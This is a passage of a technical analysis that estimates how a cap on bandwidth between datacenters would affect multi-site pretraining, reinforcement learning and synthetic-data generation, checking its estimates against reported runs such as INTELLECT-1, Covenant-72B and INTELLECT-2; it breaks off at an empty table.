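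Charles and colleagues estimate that DiLoCo finishes training sooner even over 400 Gbit/s links, partly because it tolerates larger batches and can therefore use more chips at once. Using more chips shortens the run without reducing the compute it needs, so that part of the speedup isn't a gain in effective compute. Larger batches can also raise U while lowering q. When *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* doubled the total batch for 16 replicas, utilization rose because each step took longer, but perplexity got somewhat worse.

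Hardware failures complicate the baseline for the largest runs. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* found that two replicas raised useful time from 58% to 70%, four raised it to 82%, and eight raised it 1.5-fold. The gain from eight replicas would more than offset a 1.36-fold quality penalty, so at that scale a developer might split the run into eight even on a single campus. The single-site baseline would then already include the penalty for eight replicas, and the link cap would account only for the extra idle time, longer interval or stronger compression it forces.

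## Checking the estimates against reported multi-site runs

Developers have described four large multi-site runs in enough detail to compare them with these estimates. NVIDIA split ordinary data-parallel training between two datacenters. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Google's researchers trained across the United States. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that Prime Intellect trained over the public internet. *Covenant-72B* describes a larger internet run, in which anyone could contribute chips and a blockchain network rewarded useful contributions.

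| | NVIDIA | Google | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 340 billion | 12 billion | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Training tokens | not given | not given | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute | not given | not given | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Replicas and distance | 2 datacenters, about 1,000 km apart | 8 replicas in 4 US regions | up to 14 replicas on 3 continents | up to 20 replicas on the internet |
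| Link speed | not given | 2–5 Gbit/s | 0.5–4 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s down, 0.11 up (as stated) |
| Method | data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo | DiLoCo, H = 100, 8 bits | SparseLoCo, H = 30, 2 bits |
| Chips busy | over 96% of single-site speed | about single-site speed | 83–96% of the time | 94.5% of the time |
| Single-site control | speed only | speed only | speed only | none |

In the two internet runs, a replica was usually one server with eight chips, so these "sites" were tiny compared with a datacenter.

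### Keeping chips busy over long distances

NVIDIA tested training its Nemotron-4 340B model on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then repeated the test with half of the chips in Ashburn, Virginia. The two datacenters exchanged their summed gradients in chunks while computation continued. Splitting the run reduced the chips' useful arithmetic from 51% to 49% of their theoretical maximum.

A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the datacenters and back. That is about twice the round-trip time over 1,000 km of straight fiber, but negligible compared with a training step of several seconds.

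NVIDIA did not say how fast the link was, but the formulas for data-parallel training give a range. If the chips were H100s and each batch had 8 million tokens, each step would take about 10.5 seconds to compute, and each datacenter would have to send 5.44 Tbit. If the exchange overlapped perfectly with computation, a link of about 0.5 Tbit/s would be fast enough to avoid any delay. Without any overlap, keeping the chips busy 96% of the time would require about 12 Tbit/s. At 25 Gbit/s, the exchange would last more than three and a half minutes, and the chips would compute for about 5% of the time.

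The test therefore supports the estimate that distance alone reduces training efficiency only slightly, but it doesn't show the effect of a tight cap on bandwidth between sites. The lack of a quality comparison hardly matters here, because data-parallel training computes the same updates at two sites as at one.

Google's run used much slower links, with a bandwidth that Douillard gives as 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Existing internet connections between datacenters can roughly provide this. The eight replicas were spread across the Midwest (one), the South (two), the Great Plains (two) and the West (three). Training ran about as fast as with all eight in one datacenter, because the exchange of each fragment reliably finished within one inner step. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

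These two observations agree with the formulas, and we can check this without knowing the step time. Decoupled DiLoCo sends one of 24 fragments per step, while data-parallel training sends everything. If a link can carry exactly one fragment per step, a full exchange takes 24 steps, so data-parallel training should be about 24 times slower. A 20-fold slowdown would mean that each fragment took about 83% of a step, which fits Google's observation that exchanges stayed hidden. This is a loose check, since any slowdown of up to 24-fold would also have passed.

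The researchers call their comparison "somewhat contrived" because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth, which a developer would do for a large run. Douillard's summary gives a speedup of more than 20 times without that qualification. The qualification matters a great deal for a developer who can buy more bandwidth. Under a link cap, reserving more would be illegal, so the comparison would be realistic.

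### Predicted and measured exchange times

INTELLECT-1 is a better test of the formulas because Jaghouar and colleagues measured the exchanges directly. The replicas trained independently for 100 steps, which took 38 minutes, then stopped training to average their outer gradients.

| Location of replicas | Median exchange | Time spent computing | Share of chips' theoretical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
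| Baseline without exchanges | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 s | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 s | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 s | 83.0% | 36.0% |

Jaghouar and colleagues also write that communication took 2% to 10% of total training time. Their own measurements give 4% to 17%.

The utilization formula for basic DiLoCo reproduces the third column from the exchange time, but that is only arithmetic. Predicting the exchange time from the link speed is a harder test. With 14 replicas and 8 bits per entry, each replica has to send 1.86 × 80 = 149 Gbit. The links carried at most 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s, so an exchange should take between 37 seconds and 5 minutes. The median exchange in the worldwide setup took nearly 8 minutes, about 1.6 times as long as predicted for even the slowest link. This corresponds to an effective speed of only 0.32 Gbit/s.

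Part of the reason is that data moves around a ring only as fast as the slowest connection allows, and internet connections sometimes slowed down for no apparent reason. The team measured the speeds continuously and reordered the ring to make its slowest link as fast as possible. The private network software that joined the servers was another bottleneck, especially between continents. Some worldwide exchanges took twice as long as the median. Dedicated fiber between a developer's own datacenters should come closer to its nominal speed, so the factor of 1.6 applies mainly to links over the public internet.

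Low-communication training still helped a lot. Exchanging 16-bit gradients at every step would have taken about 940 seconds each time at the same effective speed, compared with 23 seconds of computation, so the chips would have been busy about 2% of the time.

The numbers for Covenant-72B don't fit together as well. Each replica sent 64 out of every 4,096 entries, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position. For 72 billion parameters, that makes a message of 15.75 Gbit. Replicas uploaded their messages to online storage, and every replica then downloaded the messages of all the others. At the stated limits of 110 Mbit/s up and 500 Mbit/s down, the transfers should take:

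- 143 seconds to upload one message
- 598 seconds to download 19 others

The replicas computed for 20 minutes per round, so the estimated utilization is about 62%. *Covenant-72B* reports a utilization of 94.5% and an average communication time of 70 seconds, although the upload alone should take twice that long.

The most likely explanation is that the speeds are in megabytes per second, a unit eight times larger. With the average of 16.9 contributing replicas, uploading and downloading would then take about 80 seconds, close to the reported 70. The 12 seconds reported for an 8-billion-parameter model under the same limits is also too short if the speeds are in megabits, because uploading that model's message with the same compression would alone take 16 seconds at 110 Mbit/s.

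If this explanation is right, the replicas had about 4 Gbit/s for downloads and 0.9 Gbit/s for uploads. Taking the stated speeds literally would overstate the method's tolerance of a bandwidth cap by a factor of about eight.

It would also change the comparison with INTELLECT-1. The paper contrasts its 70-second exchanges with an average of 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1, whose model was a seventh of the size. SparseLoCo sent far less data per parameter, but every replica downloads every message and so received 250 to 300 Gbit per exchange, more than the 149 Gbit that an INTELLECT-1 replica sent and received. The shorter exchanges must therefore have come from faster connections.

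### Losses that utilization leaves out

Both internet runs lost chip time that their utilization figures don't include. When a new server joined INTELLECT-1, the other servers paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. Jaghouar and colleagues had tried letting the others continue, but the newcomers' first steps caused small spikes in the loss, so they chose to pause for safety. New servers joined only every few days, so the pauses took up about 1% of the time. A worse problem arose when 4 of 12 replicas disappeared at once. Training became unstable, and the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

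Covenant-72B lost much more. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 of the updates went into the model. A scoring system discarded the rest because they looked copied or faulty, or because they exceeded the limit of 20 per round. The organizers kept more participants than they needed so that replacements were ready when someone dropped out. If all participants had similar hardware, about 31% of the computation went unused, and communication time reduced the useful share of the available chip time to about 65%.

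A company that owns all its sites does not have to pay outside contributors for duplicate or suspicious work, so these losses belong in an estimate for open networks but not in one for a frontier developer with limited bandwidth between its datacenters.

Fewer participants than expected joined Covenant-72B, so the organizers held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to stretch the schedule. After about 110,000 inner steps, the loss was no longer improving much, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. Without a matching single-site run, nobody can tell how much these problems reduced model quality.

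### Too few controls to measure quality

The earlier estimates predict a substantial quality penalty for INTELLECT-1. Training a 10-billion-parameter model with 14 replicas should raise the compute needed by a factor of about 1.4, and synchronizing every 100 steps instead of every 30 should raise it by another factor of 1.2. Combined with chips computing 83% of the time in the worldwide setup, these two factors would reduce effective compute to about half of nominal compute.

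Benchmarks can't test this prediction without a control, because other differences between models are too large. Jaghouar and colleagues compare INTELLECT-1 with several models that other developers trained in single datacenters. Two of them, LLaMA-7B and MPT-7B, are the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens, but they scored 35.1% and 26.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-13B used nearly twice as much compute as LLaMA-7B and scored 46.9%. Data and training recipes can therefore matter almost as much as doubling the compute.

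INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, between the two LLaMA models, as expected from its size. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 72.3%, lower than every 7-billion-parameter model in the comparison.

Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained around the same time with a similar amount of compute. This comparison is weaker than it seems because a 1.5-billion-parameter model with that much compute must have been trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, which is a very inefficient way to lower the loss. A single-site developer who wanted the best model for that compute would have trained a larger one.

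Covenant-72B did better against models of its own size. The table shows scores from the same evaluation, with compute calculated as 6ND. (INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is lower than above because the models saw no example questions.)

| Model | Where trained | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
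| LLM360 K2, 65 billion | one cluster | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | one cluster | 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |
| Consilience, 40 billion | internet | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion | internet | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |

Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2-70B on two of these three tests with 57% of the compute. It also had newer training data, and its final phase included instructions and synthetic text, which improved its scores on the harder benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is not fully controlled. The result rules out a catastrophic failure of SparseLoCo at 72 billion parameters, but a penalty of 1.3 or even 2 times the compute could easily go undetected.

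The company Nous Research trained the Consilience model with an optimizer that compresses updates but exchanges them at every step. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all three tests, and its MMLU score was no better than guessing. The cause could be the compression, the data or something else in the training recipe, and again there is no control run to show which.

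A more recent run reportedly did include a comparison at equal compute. In November 2026, the company Core Automation reportedly trained a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles (about 14,500 km) apart, over a 25 Gbit/s link, which is the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. The result was reportedly about 1% better than standard training. If 32 billion is the total number of parameters, sending them once at 16 bits takes about 20 seconds, so synchronizing every few steps could be enough to keep the chips busy.

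A small gain with two sites is plausible, since Charles and colleagues also found a gain, of only 0.1% to 0.2%, in their larger models. How much the two-site gain matters depends on whether it was measured in loss or compute. A 1% lower loss would be worth about a fifth of the compute, but a 1% saving in compute would be too small to distinguish from noise. Either way, part of the gain could come from the outer optimizer, which also helps at a single site.

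The published runs are also unlikely to be representative. Prime Intellect and the organizers of Covenant-72B promote decentralized training, Google's researchers were presenting their own method, and NVIDIA sells the hardware. Developers who abandon a multi-site run have little reason to write about it. Consilience's poor scores appear in the table only because Nous Research had released the model and the Covenant-72B team tested it.

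### How frontier developers connect their sites

Frontier developers publish little about the links between their datacenters, but most of what is known points to fast connections and frequent synchronization. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* (Shilov, November 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are pursuing "scale-across" networking, which joins datacenters in different regions. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, October 2026) credits a gigawatt-scale supercluster with making Meta's Muse models possible. Salpekar and colleagues described Meta's training method for 100,000 chips, which averages gradients between datacenters.

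Google's clearest statement of its position is Douillard's April 2026 announcement of Decoupled DiLoCo, which calls near-perfect synchronization between chips highly effective for today's best models and presents the new method as one of several that Google is exploring for future ones. Google trained the first Gemini models at multiple sites in 2023. The Gemini technical report describes ordinary synchronous training, with data parallelism between groups of 4,096 chips, and says that Google's network was fast enough for this.

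OpenAI has not published the link speeds for GPT-4.5's multi-datacenter training. In September 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI planned to use multi-datacenter training to overtake Google's infrastructure, and argued that synchronous training at a single site was reaching its limits. According to Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 companies including Microsoft and Google were building interconnected datacenters of a gigawatt or more.

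None of these statements describes a released frontier model trained with DiLoCo or a similar method. This is weak evidence against such methods, because companies that can buy bandwidth for less than 1% of the cost of their datacenters have little reason to accept a worse model. Epoch AI suggests that Google DeepMind and Meta study decentralized training partly to reuse older hardware and survive failures. Developers' current choices are a poor guide to what they would do under a cap on bandwidth between datacenters, because a cap would change their incentives.

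### A thousandfold gap in compute

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a thousandth as much as the largest frontier runs, such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. Epoch AI also estimated that frontier training compute had been growing fivefold a year. If that continued through 2026, the largest runs now use several thousand times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

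Decentralized runs had been growing faster, at about 20-fold a year since 2020. If both trends held, they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that decentralized runs will get enough chips. The largest active network it found, which was training Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 of a leading datacenter's throughput. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, could have supplied about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network with $30 billion of infrastructure, as much as Bitcoin has, could reach about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

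Epoch AI is more optimistic about bandwidth, but one of its calculations leaves out some of the traffic. It estimates that INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times larger, and so a run with 64 times the compute, if the replicas had sent only a quarter of the entries in each update, as 4-bit numbers. Each message must also include the positions of the chosen entries, which take at least 3.2 bits each and cut the factor of eight to about 4.4. If each of the 14 replicas downloaded every other replica's message, total traffic would be higher than in INTELLECT-1's 8-bit ring. To save bandwidth, the replicas would have to send much sparser messages, as in Covenant-72B, or have the messages added together along the route.

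The quality penalty is untested at frontier scale because volunteer networks have too few chips. A frontier developer under a link cap would not face that shortage, because it already owns the datacenters. The largest low-communication run described here trained a 72-billion-parameter model without a control run, and the largest model in the controlled comparisons of replica counts has 15 billion parameters. Estimates for a 405-billion-parameter model therefore still depend on extrapolating model quality, whereas the predictions of idle time have at least some support from runs over real links.

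## Estimating the bandwidth needs of reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The estimates so far apply to pretraining on existing text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on its own attempts at tasks such as math and programming problems. RL needs much less bandwidth between sites because most of the computation goes into generating these attempts, which chips can do without exchanging gradients.

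One RL step has four stages:

1. Generator chips use the current weights (the model's parameters) to write several attempts at each task.
2. A program or another model scores the attempts, for example by checking an answer or running tests on code.
3. Updating chips compute gradients and change the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.
4. The generators receive the new weights.

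If all the updating chips are at one site, only weights going out and text coming back have to cross the long links.

### Sending out new weights

A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each is 8 Tbit, so a 10 Gbit/s link transfers it in 800 seconds. How much this slows the run depends on how often the weights change. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites generation times of 12,202 and 8,267 seconds per step for Kimi K2, a model of about that size. If the rest of a step takes 10,000 seconds and the generators stop during every transfer, they are idle about 7% of the time.

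Developers can avoid even this loss by letting the generators continue with older weights while the new ones travel. The lag is the number of steps by which the generators' weights are out of date when the updating chips use their attempts. With an allowed lag of k steps and T seconds between updates, all the chips can stay busy if

$$t_{\text{send}} + t_{\text{generate}} + t_{\text{score}} \le kT \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_{\text{send}} \le T$$

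The second condition keeps new weights from piling up faster than the link can deliver them.

Suppose generation takes 8,267 seconds, the model is updated at the same interval, and scoring takes no time. A lag of two steps then allows 16,534 seconds for sending the weights and generating. Together these take 9,067 seconds at 10 Gbit/s and 16,267 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, so even 1 Gbit/s is just enough. By comparison, pretraining the smaller 405-billion-parameter model with synchronization at every step required about 249 Gbit/s. Adding generator sites doesn't have to raise the bandwidth requirement, because each site can pass the weights on to the next.

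### Timing in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect tested this design over the public internet by training a 32-billion-parameter model on math and coding problems (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, *INTELLECT-2*, 2025). One trusted cluster updated the weights, relay servers distributed them, and volunteers' chips around the world generated answers to the problems. Each training step used 16 answers to each of 256 problems.

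Broadcasting the weights, about 496 Gbit, took 14 minutes on average, at roughly 590 Mbit/s. The team ran the system with short and long target lengths for the answers:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 14 min | 14 min |
| Generating and checking a batch | 22 min | 29 min |
| Total | 36 min | 43 min |
| Updating the weights | 22 min | 21 min |
| Time allowed by a lag of two steps | 44 min | 42 min |

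Under the first condition, there should be no waiting with short answers and about a minute of waiting with long ones. Jaghouar and colleagues used a lag of two steps and report that the updating chips were hardly ever idle. Without a lag, a step with short answers would have taken 58 minutes instead of 22.

The run provides weaker evidence about model quality, because there was no matching single-site run for comparison. The finished model scored slightly higher than its base model, QwQ-32B, on math and coding, and slightly lower on following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite outside tests in which it seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, and say it is unclear whether decentralization was the reason.

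### How much lag harms learning

Lag can harm learning because the attempts come from an older version of the model, so an update may correct mistakes that the current version no longer makes. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Jaghouar and colleagues found that rewards rose just as fast with a lag of up to four steps as with none. Epoch AI describes lags of two to five steps as common. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a recommended maximum of eight steps.

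These numbers are not directly comparable because a "step" can mean different things. INTELLECT-2 changed the weights eight times per step, so its lag of two steps amounted to 16 changes. The evidence supports using a lag of a few steps, and the trillion-parameter example needs no more than that. But the only direct comparison here used a small model and short answers, so a modest penalty at frontier scale is still possible.

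### Sending only the weights that changed

Most weights change too little in a single RL step to alter their rounded values. Generators usually store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.6, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart. A typical RL update changes a weight by around 0.000003, so moving from one value to the next takes about 1,300 updates in the same direction. The chips that update the model keep a more precise copy, in which small changes add up, and send a new value only when the rounded weight changes. The generators end up with exactly the same weights as if they had received the whole model.

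Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights stayed the same from one step to the next in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that at least 98% stayed the same in models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Coarser rounding hides more changes. In a 30-billion-parameter model, 0.61% of weights changed per step at 16 bits and 0.07% at 8 bits.

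Pretraining can't save bandwidth this way because its learning rates are about 100 times higher, according to Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*.

The messages also have to say which weights changed, but they are still far smaller than the full model:

| Test | Parameters | Full weights | Changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 112 Gbit | 0.9 Gbit |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | 128 Gbit | 1.6 Gbit |
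| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion | 1,978 Gbit | 47 Gbit |

(Jiang and colleagues deliberately changed 3% of the weights in this test, more than they measured in real training.)

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the most important example, a production run that used RL to train a coding model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The run used chips in three regions and generated attempts in both the United States and Europe. At every step, the chips updating the model uploaded the changes to cloud storage, and each generator cluster downloaded them. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes". If that means 40 Gbit, sending them takes 4 seconds at 10 Gbit/s and 40 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. With 8,267 seconds between updates, sending only the changes lowers the minimum link speed needed to keep up from about 1 Gbit/s to 5 Mbit/s.

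Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of updating a trillion-parameter model across two cloud regions. Sending the full model took 87.5 minutes, while sending only the changes took 2.5 to 5 minutes. With 32 chips updating the model, sending the full model was faster only above about 200 Gbit/s, where finding the changes took longer than the transfer time it saved. A cap on link bandwidth would therefore make sending only the changes more attractive.

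Ruan and colleagues provide the best estimate of the remaining throughput penalty. With models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and a link of 0.5 to 1 Gbit/s between the United States and Canada, their system came within 9% of the speed they calculated for a single datacenter. In their 8-billion-parameter example, generating a batch took only about 45 seconds, which left little time to transfer data in the background. Frontier runs with steps of several hours should lose less throughput.

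These savings depend on how developers train. The explanation for the unchanged weights assumes an optimizer like Adam, and Miahi and Belilovsky warn that others may behave differently. Some low-precision formats also multiply a group of weights by a shared scale factor, so changing that factor can alter many weights. A site that joins late must still download the full model, which would take 8,000 seconds at 1 Gbit/s.

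### Sending attempts back

Text takes up little space. At 4 bytes (32 bits) per token, INTELLECT-2's 4,096 answers per step would have totaled about 4.2 Gbit even if every answer had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. That is less than 1% of the size of the weights sent in the other direction.

For a larger run, the return traffic is

$$B_{\text{return}} = \text{chips} \times \text{tokens per second per chip} \times \text{bits per token}$$

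Ruan and colleagues use 5,000 tokens per second as an example rate for one H100 chip, which would be fast for a frontier-sized model. At that rate, 10,000 chips would send back 1.6 Gbit/s of text, though ordinary compression would reduce this. If the site that updates the model sends out only the changed weights, the returning text can easily become the larger flow.

Some training methods require the generators to send back much more data than the text itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, small numerical differences can cause the updating chips to use different experts than the generators did, which adds noise to training. Cursor therefore has the generators send a list of the experts used for each token in every mixture-of-experts layer. Identifying one of 384 experts takes 9 bits, so a model that uses eight experts in each of 60 layers needs 60 × 8 × 9 = 4,320 bits per token for the list,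 or 135 times as much as the token itself. The 10,000 chips in the example would then send 216 Gbit/s before compression. A developer under a tight bandwidth cap would have to compress these lists heavily or accept noisier training.

### Synthetic data

Developers also use models to generate training text for other models. This synthetic data is even easier to produce at separate sites, because the models generating it don't need new weights during the job. Each site downloads the model once and sends back text whenever the link is free.

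Ten trillion tokens at 4 bytes each total 320 Tbit, which would take 3.7 days to send at 1 Gbit/s and 37 days at 100 Mbit/s. Even the slower transfer is short enough to run alongside a long project. Sites too small to hold the whole model can also contribute. Epoch AI cites SYNTHETIC-2, a Prime Intellect project that split the model's layers among several participants.

Traffic rises sharply if the new model has to learn from the old model's probabilities as well as its words. Storing the 100 most likely tokens at each position takes 3,300 bits, with 17 bits to identify each token and 16 for its probability. The same ten trillion tokens would then take more than a year to send at 1 Gbit/s, or 38 days at 10 Gbit/s.

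### The share of compute spent on each phase

A bandwidth cap reduces a project's overall training efficiency less when more of its compute goes into RL and synthetic data. That share has grown, but the available reports don't give a percentage for a frontier developer. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from post-training and more RL compute. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor used more compute on RL for Composer 1.5 than went into pretraining its base model. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares the rising resource needs of frontier post-training with those of pretraining in early 2023.

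RL takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of these ranges, a project that used half of its FLOP for RL would spend two thirds of its chip time on RL.

If RL and synthetic data would take a share r of the chip time at a single site, the effective-compute multiplier for the whole project is

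$$q_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1-r}{q_{\text{pre}}}+\dfrac{r}{q_{\text{RL}}}}$$

where q<sub>pre</sub> and q<sub>RL</sub> are the multipliers for the two parts, including idle time. The table uses 0.91 for RL and synthetic data, from Ruan and colleagues' 9% gap, and three of the earlier results for pretraining. The first two are for eight sites at 10 Gbit/s, with four-bit and 16-bit updates. The third is for two sites that synchronize at every step over 25 Gbit/s.

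| Share of RL and synthetic data | Pretraining at 73% | Pretraining at 51% | Pretraining at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 51% | 10% |
| 25% | 77% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 81% | 65% | 18% |
| 75% | 86% | 76% | 30% |

A large RL share helps much less when the bandwidth cap severely slows pretraining, because pretraining still takes up most of the time. But a developer doesn't have to split pretraining across sites. With four equal sites and 75% of compute going to RL, one site could pretrain the next base model while the other three run RL on the current one. All the chips would stay busy, and pretraining would lose no efficiency to the cap, but it would take four times as long on a quarter of the chips. Reusing a base model for 18 months, as SemiAnalysis says OpenAI did, would make that delay easier to accept.

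### Very long attempts and updates at several sites

Attempts that last for hours or days use up the allowed lag even over a perfect link. If an attempt takes 24 hours and the weights change every 8,267 seconds, the generators' weights are more than ten steps old by the time it ends. An 800-second transfer adds only about 1% to the delay. Cursor reduces the problem by giving the generators new weights during an attempt, so at least the later tokens come from a recent version. Long attempts are therefore mainly a problem for the learning method, and more bandwidth would do little to help.

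A bandwidth cap matters more when updating is spread over several sites. In INTELLECT-2, generation used about 4.5 times as much compute as updating, so updating took 18% of the total. If the compute were split equally among five sites, one site could handle the updating. With 20 equal sites, updating would need the compute of almost four, so four sites would have to exchange gradients.

Exchanging 16-bit gradients for a trillion-parameter model among four sites takes 2,400 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. An RL step that updates the weights eight times would need eight exchanges, which would take 19,200 seconds, more than twice the 8,267 seconds between steps in the earlier example. The sites could instead use DiLoCo and exchange once every eight inner steps. Miahi and Belilovsky tested this with four replicas and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In most tests, DiLoCo's results were close to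 those of ordinary data-parallel training. Sending only the changes large enough to alter the rounded weights made the 7-billion-parameter model's messages 17 times smaller without a clear loss of quality.

However, the longest intervals found to be stable were eight steps for three of the models and four for the other. The generators work from the last shared weights, so their attempts match each replica less closely the longer it trains alone. Pretraining can run for hundreds of steps between exchanges, so a developer with many small sites can save less bandwidth by synchronizing less often in RL than in pretraining.

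## Adjusting the estimate as chips outpace network links

Most of the pretraining estimates so far assume a model with 405 billion parameters and a step time of 26 seconds. Frontier runs move away from those figures every year. If exchanges run entirely behind computation, the link speed a run needs is

$$B = \frac{2(M-1)}{M}\cdot\frac{N\,b}{H\,S}$$

for M sites, N parameters, b bits per parameter, H inner steps between exchanges and a step time of S seconds. Faster chips shorten S, so keeping the same interval takes a faster link.

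### Computing speed and network speed per chip

This table compares NVIDIA's main training chips since 2020. Computing speeds are theoretical peaks in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, and network speeds are for one direction. The last column shows the link speed two sites would need to train the 405-billion-parameter model while exchanging data at every step. The calculation assumes that the 26-second step time is for H100s and that the number of chips, the batch size and the share of peak speed the chips reach stay the same.

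| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Network, Gbit/s | Operations per bit of network | Link needed, Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 200 | 1,560 | 78 |
| H100 | 1,000 | 400 | 2,500 | 249 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 400 | 5,625 | 560 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 800 | 2,813 | 560 |
| Rubin (72-chip rack) | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,500 | 996 |

The A100 and H100 speeds come from NVIDIA's (2022) announcement of the H100. NVIDIA's listed speeds for the B200 and B300 apply only when the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, so the table halves those speeds. For Rubin, NVIDIA lists a total of 1.8 Tbit/s per chip in each direction. The table counts only the 1.6 Tbit/s that the reseller WWT attributes to the main network cards, since the other rows also leave out secondary cards.

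From the A100 to Rubin, computing speed grew 12.8-fold and network speed eightfold, so the ratio of computing speed to network speed rose by a factor of 1.6 in six years, though unevenly. The B200 more than doubled the H100's computing speed with no increase in network speed, and NVIDIA then doubled the network speed with each of the next two chips. The choice of system matters as much as the chip generation, because a Rubin chip in NVIDIA's eight-chip server has a network speed of only 800 Gbit/s.

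The gap is wider in FP8, an 8-bit format that doubles the H100's speed but more than quadruples Rubin's. Operations per bit in FP8 have roughly doubled since the H100, from 5,000 to 10,900.

*When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) estimates that the gap between computing and network capacity widens by 12% to 19% a year, compared with about 8% in the table. Its chip comparison ends with the B200, the least favorable point in the series. Google's newest training chip also goes against the trend, with up to four times the datacenter network bandwidth of its predecessor (Gupta and Mugazambi, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, 2026).

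Chip makers can therefore keep networks roughly in step with computing speed when they choose to. But a cap holds the links between sites at the legal limit, so the ratio of computing speed to link speed grows as fast as computing speed itself, which is about 53% a year in the table. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds faster growth of 68.7% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, probably because its longer series includes the jump in 2017, when NVIDIA added special units for matrix arithmetic.

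### Larger models on faster clusters

Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, much faster than the speed of a single chip. Developers get the rest mainly by using more chips, and they train larger models with them. Epoch AI worked out how this affects the link in a footnote to its 2025 article on training over the internet. Suppose the number of parameters grows by a factor n:

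1. The number of training tokens grows in proportion to the parameters, so the run needs n² times as much compute.
2. The run takes the same number of days, so the chips together must be n² times as fast.
3. The batch grows with the 0.3 power of the number of tokens, or n<sup>0.3</sup>.

One step then takes n × n<sup>0.3</sup> times as much arithmetic, on a cluster that is n² times as fast. The step time changes by a factor of

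$$\frac{n\cdot n^{0.3}}{n^2} = n^{-0.7}$$

Meanwhile, each exchange carries n times as much data. With the same interval and the same number of bits per parameter, the link speed has to grow by

$$\frac{n}{n^{-0.7}} = n^{1.7}$$

Compute grows as n², so the required link speed grows as compute to the power 0.85. Ten times the compute needs a link 7.1 times as fast.

Epoch AI used the argument to estimate that INTELLECT-1 could have been 2.7 times as large if computation and communication had overlapped perfectly. Its replicas computed for 38 minutes and then exchanged data for about 7. With perfect overlap, an exchange could take 38 minutes, or 5.4 times as long, without delaying training. The model couldn't grow by that much because a larger model would run on a faster cluster, which would finish the 100 steps between exchanges sooner and leave less time for each exchange.

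The next table applies the same rule to two sites and the 405-billion-parameter model, with 16-bit updates:

| Compute | Parameters | Step time | Link for an exchange at every step | Shortest interval at 25 Gbit/s | Exchanges in 100 days at 25 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
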